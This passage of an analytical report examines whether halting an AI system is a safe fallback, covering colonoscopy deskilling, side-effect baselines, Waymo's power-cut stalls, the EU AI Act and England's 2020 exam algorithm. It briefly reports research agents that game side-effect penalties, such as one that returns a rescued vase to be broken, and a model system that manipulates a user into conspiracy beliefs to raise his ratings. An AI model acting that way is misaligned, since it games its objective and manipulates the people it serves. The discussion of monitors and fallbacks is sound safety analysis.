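In many organisations, the fallback for an AI system is the people who did the work before, which works only if they can still do it well. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, because clinics routinely record how often a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

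*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it arrived, while doctors were getting used to it.

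Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided colonoscopies afterward, or 60 fewer patients in every 1,000. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

With the AI system on, the rate was 25.3 percent. That is about three points better than the same doctors' unaided rate in those months, but about three points worse than their rate before the system was introduced, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether the system seems to help or harm therefore depends on which of these two rates is used for comparison. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because using it had already made doctors worse at the unaided examinations in the comparison group.

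The study has weaknesses, and Budzyń and colleagues list many of them. They did not assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. Poland did suspend its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors might have found less simply because they were tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

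The drop was largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Chance would also produce this pattern if those centres had been having an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

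A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 is the closest to a replication, but its results point in the opposite direction. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

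| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the system. After it was removed, their rate returned to about its earlier level, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase. This is the clearest counterexample to hysteresis among these studies, because the system's benefit largely disappeared when the system was removed.

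The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish result, because the Polish centres never removed their system. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors still used AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings may be right, if doctors do worse without AI while they are used to having it and recover once it is gone for good. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a smaller lasting loss, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent.

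Other studies are more reassuring, but limited. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) discusses a three-year study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one centre. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had been good at it became better. However, the study's team included developers of the AI system, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. The editorial also describes the Polish decline as following the withdrawal of AI, which confuses the two situations that Pedersen and colleagues keep apart. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own, but they studied only six doctors.

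A backup's value depends on how well people work at the moment they take over. In the Norwegian trial, the examinations after removal took place four to six months later, on average, than those with AI. If the doctors did badly for the first two weeks and then recovered, the average would hardly show it. The Polish figures come closer to measuring the moment of a switch, since they cover days when the system was off during a period when doctors were used to having it. They also cast doubt on the idea that people can stay in practice by doing some of the work unaided, because nearly half of the examinations in those three months were unaided and the rate still fell.

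A hospital could test its own fallback by turning the system off on unannounced days and recording what its doctors find. It would need many such days, because with 100 unaided examinations before and 100 after, a fall in the detection rate from 28 to 22 percent could easily be due to chance. Even with 1,443 examinations, the Polish study could only estimate the fall as between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

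## Is stopping or doing nothing a neutral fallback?

A hospital can turn off its AI colonoscopy system for a day because doctors can do the examination without it. Where nobody can take over, turning off an AI system stops the work. Engineers often accept this because many machines are safe when stopped.

Once the vehicle in the earlier example has stopped short of the wall, it stays safe without fuel, sensors or further commands, because the danger came from its own motion.

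Switching off an AI system that works in a society stops only the AI system, whereas braking acts on the vehicle itself. People still fall ill, rent still comes due and infections still spread. Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the society is in what Heitzig and colleagues call a shelter, a region where it stays within its limits without management.

For some social tasks, stopping is close to neutral. If somebody switches off an AI system that drafts amendments to a tax code, last year's code stays in force. Inflation slowly makes its thresholds outdated, but officials have months to respond. If the system approves tax refunds instead, switching it off delays families' money from the first day.

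### Three baselines for measuring harm

Whether a halt does harm depends on the course of events that people compare it with, the comparison baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines for AI agents that should do a task without needless disruption, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. At each step they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

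reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much that matters.

One baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took it off the belt under two of the three measures of deviation from this baseline.

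Another baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But in a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, and under several versions of the penalty it then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty counted an intact vase as a deviation.

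The last baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment. Because some effects are delayed, Krakovna and colleagues project what would happen in each case if the agent then stayed idle, and compare the outcomes. Agents trained with this baseline left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

Judging an agent's side effects by comparing its actions with doing nothing has a weakness that matters for societies. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest comparing its actions with following the road instead, but say that such a default is hard to define for every task.

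In a social system, the three baselines can give different answers about whether an AI system does any good. Suppose a health service uses an AI system to prevent a certain kind of injury. There were 100 cases a month before the service introduced it, and there are 120 now. The population has aged, so there would be 140 if the system had never run. Staff have come to rely on it, so there would be 150 if it stopped today.

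| Comparison baseline | Cases a month under the baseline | Cases a month with the AI system | Apparent effect of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 120 | 20 more |
| Never having acted | 140 | 120 | 20 fewer |
| Ceasing to act now | 150 | 120 | 30 fewer |

A monitor that used the starting state as its baseline would classify the system as harmful and switch it off, which would raise the number of cases from 120 to 150 a month. Turning the system off also leads to 10 more cases a month than never having turned it on, because staff have come to rely on it.

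A neighbouring health service deciding whether to adopt the system needs the figure of 140, and officials deciding whether to stop it this month need the figure of 150. Both figures are estimates of things that did not happen. The figure of 100 is the only one that anybody has counted, but it is not the one needed for either decision.

Using the last baseline also makes dependence look like success. If staff came to rely on the system so heavily that stopping it would lead to 200 cases a month, the system would appear to prevent 80 of them, although patients would be no better off than before.

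Comparing the two courses over a longer period corrects some of this. Suppose each further month of use adds one case to every month after the stop. Stopping now leads to 150 cases a month from now on. Stopping a month later leads to 120 cases in the first month and 151 in each month after that. The delay avoids 30 cases in the first month, but after 30 more months it has added as many as it avoided. A comparison covering only the first month would favor delay every time it was made.

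### The do-nothing counterfactual in ARIA's plans

ARIA's safety specifications may limit the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", as Ammann puts it. Doing nothing could mean that the AI system never acts or that it takes no further action.

In the programme's earlier plan, Dalrymple was more specific about which harms to count. The limit applies to people harmed by the AI system who would have escaped harm if it had done nothing and every unknown factor had turned out the same way. This is stricter than comparing totals. The fall from 140 cases to 120 could happen because the system prevents 50 injuries and causes 30 others. Dalrymple's definition would count all 30 without subtracting the 50 prevented.

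The choice of baseline matters most when the backup is to switch the AI system off. If "do nothing" means ceasing to act now, the backup and the baseline are the same, so by definition the backup does no harm. A verifier could then certify a shutdown that raises the number of cases from 120 to 150. If "do nothing" means never having acted, the same shutdown harms at least 10 people a month who would otherwise have been safe, and the specification has to allow for them.

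A shutdown is therefore better judged against what would have happened if the system had never acted, but this becomes harder to estimate as time passes. After five years, nobody can say with much confidence whether the health service would have hired more nurses or bought a competitor's system. Krakovna and colleagues also note that inaction can mean either that nobody ever turns the system on or that it runs but always does nothing. The two may be equivalent for a robot in a room, but a hospital that has bought a system and let staff go is worse off with an idle system than if it had never bought one.

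### The AstraZeneca pause

In March 2021, several European governments had to decide whether to stop using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which was already protecting people. Some recipients had developed blood clots, and nobody yet knew whether the vaccine was the cause. Seventeen EU member states had suspended it by March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*.

Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*, set out the case for pausing a vaccine. A pause lets regulators investigate without exposing more people to a risk of unknown size. It may also preserve public confidence by showing that the authorities take safety seriously. The authorities also had a real warning to act on, because Germany had seven cases of a severe clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, significantly more than it would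 normally expect.

The European Medicines Agency found on March 18 that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed within about a week. On April 7 the agency listed unusual clots with low blood platelets as a very rare side effect, so the suspicion was correct.

In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) estimated how many more people would die if vaccination paused. They simulated the epidemic in Italy and France with and without an interruption to a programme giving 100,000 doses a day.

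| Length of pause | Extra COVID-19 deaths, Italy | Extra COVID-19 deaths, France |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 |

For comparison, they took the reported rate of about six clots per million vaccinated people and assumed that the vaccine caused every clot and that every clot was fatal. That gives 0.6 deaths a day.

These estimates are rough and probably too high. Faranda and colleagues assume that nobody receives another vaccine instead. In their model, 1.5 percent of infected people also die each day and infections last about 2.7 days on average, so about 4 percent of infected people die. Pugh and colleagues cite a 1.7 percent risk of death for infected people aged 70 to 74. If 1 percent of infected people died, the estimate for a three-day pause in Italy would fall to about 65 deaths.

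Even then, the pause is hard to justify by the clots it prevented in those three days. About 300,000 people missed a dose, so the vaccine would have had to kill more than 200 people per million, about 50 times the rate of clot cases in Germany, for the pause to prevent as many deaths as it caused. The pause has to be justified by the chance that the risk was far greater than the early reports suggested, or by its effect on public trust.

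The evidence on trust doesn't clearly favor either side. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension, but the effect was mostly short-lived. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 European countries that paused and later resumed use of the vaccine with 9 that never paused. Uptake of a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52 percent lower after a pause, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

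Their comparison could miss a loss of trust that crossed borders, because people in countries that kept using the vaccine also heard that neighbouring countries had paused it. Jain and Lorgelly mention a poll from that time in which people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the vaccine unsafe than safe. But the results give little support to the fear that a short pause would do lasting damage to vaccination, and they show no sign that it helped.

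The harm from a pause depends heavily on what people get in the meantime. Pugh and colleagues argue that a pause may do little harm if people can have another safe vaccine at once. It does more harm when supplies are short, the virus is common and the people next in line are old. The risk of death for infected people was about 0.3 percent at ages 55 to 59 and 8.3 percent above 80, so a week's delay could be almost 30 times as dangerous for the older group.

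Governments could also limit who received the vaccine without stopping its use entirely. Britain kept using it during the investigation and decided in April to offer people under 30 an alternative. Germany resumed using it at the end of March for people over 60 and priority groups. These limits protect the people for whom the balance of benefit and risk is least favourable, but officials need to know who those people are, and data on age became available only in April.

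### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

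This is a sensible fallback for one car, because the wait is usually short and other drivers can go around. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the checks as a precaution when it began operating and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed.

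This can happen suddenly, even when each car behaves exactly as it does on an ordinary day. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If cars send 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. If they send 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to join will wait 15 minutes.

Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop from which a car can't proceed without outside help, but more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

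The cars still got in the way of the emergency services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could put lives at risk after an earthquake.

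Engineers who check each car separately would miss the danger of many cars stopping at once. A car stopped at an intersection breaks no rule about collisions and can stay there indefinitely. But a city also needs to keep its streets passable for ambulances, and whether they are passable depends on how many cars stop at once and where. Every car can therefore be in its own recoverable set while the fleet as a whole violates that requirement.

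Waymo responded by making each car less cautious in a power cut. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often, and it has added an alarm for sudden increases in requests. On the day of the power cut, requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. It then told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. A parked car is a better fallback than one stopped in traffic, but parking a whole fleet requires hundreds of spaces.

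### What the EU's AI Act asks of a halt

European law will require a safe way to stop many AI systems that have no obvious state of rest. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, rating people's credit and selecting job applicants.

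Read literally, the "safe state" in Article 14 is a state of the AI system. An AI system that handles benefits might then comply if it shuts down without losing any records, even if claimants go unpaid. But under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If "safe" is read in light of that purpose, a halt that leaves families without money for food does not qualify.

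Companies have time to work this out. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems, partly so that standards and guidelines would be ready first. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for benefits, credit and hiring, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

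One of those standards, on human oversight, is a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until October 7. DIN's contents list has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an AI system's output, and another for "Safe state transition", which at least separates undoing a decision from stopping safely. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is not specific to any sector. Such a standard can call for a safe state but can hardly specify one for a benefits office, so the company that supplies the system or the office that uses it probably has to choose one.

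Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 new benefit claims a week, of which 900 are valid, and the office has enough staff to decide 300. The table shows what would happen under four possible rules if the system stopped for one week, assuming that staff make no mistakes and take claims in no particular order.

| Rule during the halt | Eligible claimants left without money | Ineligible claimants paid |
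|---|---|---|
| Nobody decides new claims | 900 | 0 |
| Staff decide 300 and the rest wait | 630 | 0 |
| The office pays every claim provisionally | 0 | 100 |
| Staff decide 300 and the office pays the rest provisionally | 0 | 70 |

The AI system stops in all four cases, but the claimants' situations are very different. If the office lets claims wait, the effects also last after the AI system returns. After four weeks under the second rule, 2,800 claims are waiting. If the AI system then returns and the staff keep helping, the office can decide 1,300 claims a week, 300 more than arrive, so it needs over nine weeks to clear the backlog.

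Halting credit or hiring decisions is not neutral, because the delay can harm applicants. A lender that stops rating applicants for a week makes no bad loans that week, but someone who needs a loan to repair a work van loses work. An employer can often postpone a hiring decision for a week with little harm to itself, while an unemployed applicant loses a week's pay.

### Tolerable instead of neutral

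Defenders of Simplex switching can reply that none of this matters to the proof, because the backup only has to be tolerable, meaning that it keeps the system inside the constraint set. It doesn't have to do as well as the AI system or leave the world as it would otherwise have been. The violent pull-up of Auto GCAS isn't neutral for the pilot, but it is much better than hitting the ground. Under Dalrymple's plan for ARIA, the backup would likewise perform its task less well in exchange for stronger safety guarantees.

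This reply is right about the theory, and it changes what designers must establish. In the health service example, suppose the limit is 160 cases a month. Stopping the AI system leads to 150 cases, so stopping can serve as the backup. If the limit is 130, the service stays within it while the AI system runs, at 120 cases, but stopping the system would exceed it. The service would then be inside the constraint set but outside the recoverable set, and would need a better backup, such as nurses in reserve.

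A halt that is tolerable today can also become intolerable without any visible change. If a halt now would lead to 150 cases and reliance adds one a month, a halt in under a year would lead to more than 160, even though the service would have kept recording 120 throughout. A monitor therefore has to track what would happen after a stop as well as what is happening now. Short trial shutdowns, like a hospital's unannounced days without its AI system, could show what would happen.

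Duration is a harder problem for the reply, because the Simplex proof requires the backup to keep the system safe indefinitely, and many social fallbacks are tolerable only for a while. In the estimates for Italy, a pause almost five times as long causes more than six times as many deaths, because each infection leads to others. A short pause with a fixed end, like a trading halt on a stock exchange, needs something to follow it.

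Designers could meet the requirement with a chain of fallbacks, each of which has to last only until the next is ready. Suppose the benefits office adopts the last rule in the table and pays €200 a week for each claim. It adds 70 ineligible claimants every week and pays them about €1.1 million over 12 weeks. If the office has set that much aside, it has 12 weeks to train enough staff to decide every claim.

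## Who decides which states of a society count as safe?

Whether a backup is tolerable depends on where the limits are set, and the people who live with those limits often disagree about them. Adopting the strictest limit works only if they all want to protect the same thing. Otherwise, a system may have no recoverable set that satisfies everyone's limits, even if it has one for each person's limits.

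### Two groups and three states

Suppose a system must move one step up or down a line of numbered states each turn. Group A accepts only states 0 and 1, and group B accepts only states 1 and 2.

A controller can satisfy group A forever by moving back and forth between states 0 and 1, which make up group A's viability kernel. Group B's kernel is states 1 and 2, so state 1 is in both. But if both groups' limits apply, state 1 is the only permitted state, and the joint kernel is empty because the system has to leave state 1 on the next turn.

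In general, with K for the viability kernel,

K(A and B together) ⊆ K(A) ∩ K(B)

Any policy that satisfies both groups also satisfies each one, so the joint kernel always lies inside the overlap of the two groups' separate kernels. The overlap can be larger because it may contain states in which the groups need different moves. In state 1, group A needs the system to go down and group B needs it to go up. Designers who computed the two kernels separately and kept the overlap would wrongly certify state 1 as safe. Giving each group its own monitor wouldn't help, since A's monitor would block every move up from state 1 and B's would block every move down.

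A controller can still decide whose limits the system breaks. If the system stays between states 0 and 2, it spends every other turn in state 1 and the rest in state 0 or 2, so it breaks one group's limits half the time. If it moves only between 0 and 1, those limits are always group B's. If it alternates between visiting 0 and visiting 2, it breaks each group's limits on a quarter of the turns.

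Either of two changes would create a joint recoverable set. If the system could stay where it is, the controller could hold it in state 1. If group A also accepted state 2, the controller could move the system between states 1 and 2. Engineers might be able to make the first change, but only group A can make the second.

### Why "safe" stays vague

Real groups rarely state their limits as clearly as these two. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't make a word like "safe" precise. They compare the problem to the old puzzle of which grain of sand you must remove before a heap is no longer a heap. Philosophers have given three main answers, and Dobbe and colleagues find all three in AI research.

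Some philosophers think "safe" has an exact boundary and people just don't know where it is. Engineers who think of safety this way try to learn people's preferences by observing what they do. That works badly where behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it would amount to surveillance. Others think no single scheme can capture everything people value. Critics of AI who share this view tend to reject some systems outright, such as facial recognition, but that leaves open what to build instead. On a third view, a word means what a community agrees it means. Fairness researchers have produced many mathematical definitions in this spirit, but somebody still has to choose among them.

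Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" if the choice between them matters a great deal but neither is better and they are not equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would settle the matter. Someone torn between stable prices and full employment is unlikely to be won over by a hundred extra jobs. A safety specification nevertheless needs numbers, and choosing them determines how much of one goal can be given up for the other. An earlier version of the argument, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), follows Chang in holding that people resolve such a choice by committing to one option, because their reasons don't decide it.

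Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected by a system to help set its specification, rather than have developers make that commitment on their behalf. They also want those people to be able to object to the specification throughout the system's life, and they would keep open the option of not building the system if objections persist. They admit that including more people makes it harder to reach a decision. They offer questions to ask at each stage but no rule for ending the discussion, and someone has to end it before a Simplex proof can begin.

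### When the system changes what people accept

Even a settled agreement can shift if the AI system influences the people who made it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose preferences can change, including through the system's actions. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

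In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100 per step, but once he has seen some, he becomes a believer and rates it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because the total becomes positive at the third step. If it always uses the preferences Bob started with, it doesn't show him any. But if Bob is already a believer at the start, the same rule makes the system keep him one, and draw him back if he changes his mind.

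Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts, and find a cost in each.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Gives the system even more freedom to influence people |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
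| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | May permit little besides inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Makes the system less capable and still permits clickbait |
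| Privileged | One version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers must justify their choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version the person could become, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

The last rule is the most cautious, but its baseline is inaction, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define in practice.

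Limits raise the same problem as rewards. Suppose patients accept any waiting time up to 10 percent longer than last year's. A monitor that used their current view would let the wait more than double in eight years without raising an alarm. Keeping the first year's limit would detect the increase, but it would also hold the clinic to that limit if patients later preferred longer waits in return for longer appointments.

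In earlier examples, where an AI system used up fuel or trained clerks, the remedy was to count the fuel and the clerks as part of the state. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding people's preferences to the state is not enough here. Designers could then predict how the preferences will change, but they still wouldn't know which ones should count.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In August 2020, the British government replaced the A-level grades assigned by an algorithm with a fallback because the public would not accept them. A levels are the exams that decide most university places in England, and the algorithm was a statistical model much simpler than current AI.

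The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had cancelled the summer exams on March 18 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had advised holding them with social distancing. Williamson instead directed Ofqual to produce calculated grades without excessive grade inflation, as its chair at the time recounts (Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*).

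Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject. The model then predicted each school's spread of grades in a subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams. Suppose it predicted that 10 percent of a class of 30 would get an A*, the top grade, and 20 percent an A. The top three students would get an A*, the next six would get an A, and the tenth would get at most a B, whatever grade the teacher had submitted.

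The model gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, because it couldn't reliably predict grades for small groups. In tests on 2019 data, it placed more than 90 percent of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects, but that isn't accurate enough for a student who needs an A and gets a B.

Students received their results on August 13. The algorithm had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' grades and raised 2.2 percent, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Based on the counts in that analysis, about two in three students had at least one grade lowered.

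The government was already changing the policy. After Scotland dropped a similar model, Williamson had decided to let students appeal on the basis of practice exams, a plan Ofqual considered very risky. *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (Education Committee, 2020) includes Taylor's account of the weekend. At about 3 p.m. on Saturday, Ofqual published rules for these appeals that it had agreed with Williamson's office. That evening Williamson telephoned to object that the rules didn't match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about 10 p.m., and the rules came off the website. By then, the appeals looked likely to give 85 to 90 percent of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, while leaving out a few who had no suitable practice exam. On Sunday evening, Ofqual decided to abandon the calculated grades.

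*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) announced on Monday, August 17, that each student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. This fallback was available immediately only because the algorithm had needed teachers' grades as an input. Ofqual had rejected using teachers' grades alone because the national results would have been "implausibly high".

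The algorithm had awarded an A or A* for 27.6 percent of entries, up from 25.2 percent in 2019 (Schools Week, *A-level results 2020*, 2020). Based on figures in Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020), teachers' grades alone would have made it 37.7 percent. Giving each student the higher of the two grades raised it to 38.1 percent, according to NAHT, a school leaders' union. The table, from Ofqual's final analysis, shows how this varied between types of school.

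| Share of grades at A or A* | 2019 exams | 2020 algorithm | 2020 final grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies (state-funded) | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education colleges | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

Members of the committee objected that the algorithm had favoured private schools, whose small classes often kept their teachers' generous grades. Taylor replied that it had reduced those schools' advantage. Both claims can be right, because the algorithm widened the percentage-point gap between private schools and sixth-form colleges compared with 2019 but narrowed it compared with teachers' grades. The gap was 21 points in 2019, 27 under the algorithm and 29 in the final grades, which were almost all teachers' grades. As a ratio, however, the gap was largest under the algorithm,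 at 2.2 to 1, and smallest in the final grades, at 1.9 to 1.

Whether the algorithm lowered richer or poorer students' results more also depends on the measure. The committee's chair cited figures for grades C and above, where poorer students lost more. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) shows that richer students lost more at A and A*.

### What each side was protecting

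Taylor explained the conflict to the Education Committee with an example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 percent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would get a lower grade in the exam. To keep grades comparable with other years, the algorithm had to award about 800 As and select about 200 students to get lower grades. But each student could reasonably expect an A, and teachers who estimated each student's most likely grade would give all 1,000 an A.

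The government and Ofqual were protecting a state in which grades mean the same across schools and years, while students were protecting one in which nobody receives a lower grade than their teachers expected without a chance to prove those teachers right. Exams normally allow both, because the 200 students who miss an A have had that chance. Without exams, no set of grades could satisfy both sides. Ofqual's legal duties conflicted in the same way, since it had to keep standards constant and also command public confidence.

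The students' limit was about how they got a grade, so a monitor that checked only the national spread of grades could not have detected the algorithm breaking it. Ofqual had planned autumn exams for disappointed students, but these came too late for most university places that year. Taylor concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable.

The reversal also changed the limits after universities had acted on the old ones. Courses in medicine, dentistry and veterinary science, where the government restricts places, had already filled when the grades changed (Times Higher Education's *Government agrees to fund extra medical places in England* (2020)). Some students now had the grades for courses with no places left. The government lifted the restrictions and promised extra money for expensive subjects. It had also announced the end of a temporary cap on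 student numbers, and some students received a deferred place (UK government (2020)). Unless universities added places the following year, deferrals left fewer for the next applicants.

A Simplex proof assumes that the constraint set stays fixed. If officials can change it while the system runs, a state that was recoverable may no longer be. In August 2020, for example, the rules for awarding grades changed several times within a week. Designers could require enough notice of such changes for others to adjust.

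Some of the harm fell on later students, who had to compete with the class of 2020, as Taylor had warned. Exams were cancelled again in 2021, and Williamson promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation quotes this remark in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) and is concerned that public bodies may now avoid useful models. Ofqual brought grades back toward their earlier level in 2023 (Whittaker (2026), in *A-level results 2026*). It took about three years to restore the state that Ofqual had tried to protect, whereas students obtained the one they wanted within four days.

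The restoration may not be complete. The share of grades at A or A* was 28.3 percent in 2026, about three percentage points above 2019, according to the Education Policy Institute's *Level 3 results day 2026* (2026). This doesn't prove that grading is still more generous, because the students and their choice of subjects have changed too. Ofqual's *A level and level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) attributes the latest small rise mostly to stronger candidates in maths.

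### Agreement on a few catastrophes

Defenders of Simplex switching can answer that a constraint set doesn't have to settle every dispute. People who disagree about exam grades still agree that a famine or a nationwide power failure is a disaster, and designers could make the constraint set rule out only a short list of such events. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a societal risk curve as one way to specify this. The curve sets how often accidents of each size may happen. For example, it might allow one accident per century that kills ten people and one per 100,000 years that kills a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues want these criteria to come from collective deliberation, if possible.

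A short list of catastrophic states makes the constraint set larger, which makes recovery easier. In the example with two groups, if both agree that only states below 0 or above 2 are catastrophic, then states 0, 1 and 2 are all recoverable. But the monitor would let the system move between 0 and 1 forever, breaking group B's own limits every other turn. Whoever sets the advanced controller's goals would then decide the groups' dispute, and the safety proof would not cover that decision.

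No such list of catastrophes would have ruled out England's exam grades, whether the algorithm or teachers set them. A monitor using it would not have switched, yet all four nations of the United Kingdom dropped their models. The list would also miss a benefits office that leaves 630 eligible people without money for a week, and a feed algorithm that shifts its users' political opinions. It comes closer to covering Waymo's stalled cars, if it includes blocked ambulances. The pause in AstraZeneca vaccinations is harder to classify, because both pausing and continuing put lives at risk. A rule against any avoidable death would have forbidden both, so people would have had to agree on an acceptable number of deaths.

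Agreeing on which outcomes are catastrophic therefore settles a large part of the specification for a power grid or a water supply, but only a small part of the specification for a school system, a welfare office or a social network.

### Setting limits by bargaining

People could negotiate the limits that the short list doesn't cover. ARIA's programme includes research on this. Ammann wants methods for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining rules that can combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known.

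The best-known bargaining rule, due to the mathematician John Nash, chooses the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. In the example with two groups, suppose that each group's gain is the share of turns on which the system respects that group's limits, and that failure to agree would leave both with nothing. Moving between 0 and 1 gives group A all the turns and group B half of them, for a product of 0.5. Visiting both ends alternately gives each group three-quarters, for a product of about 0.56, so Nash's rule favours it.

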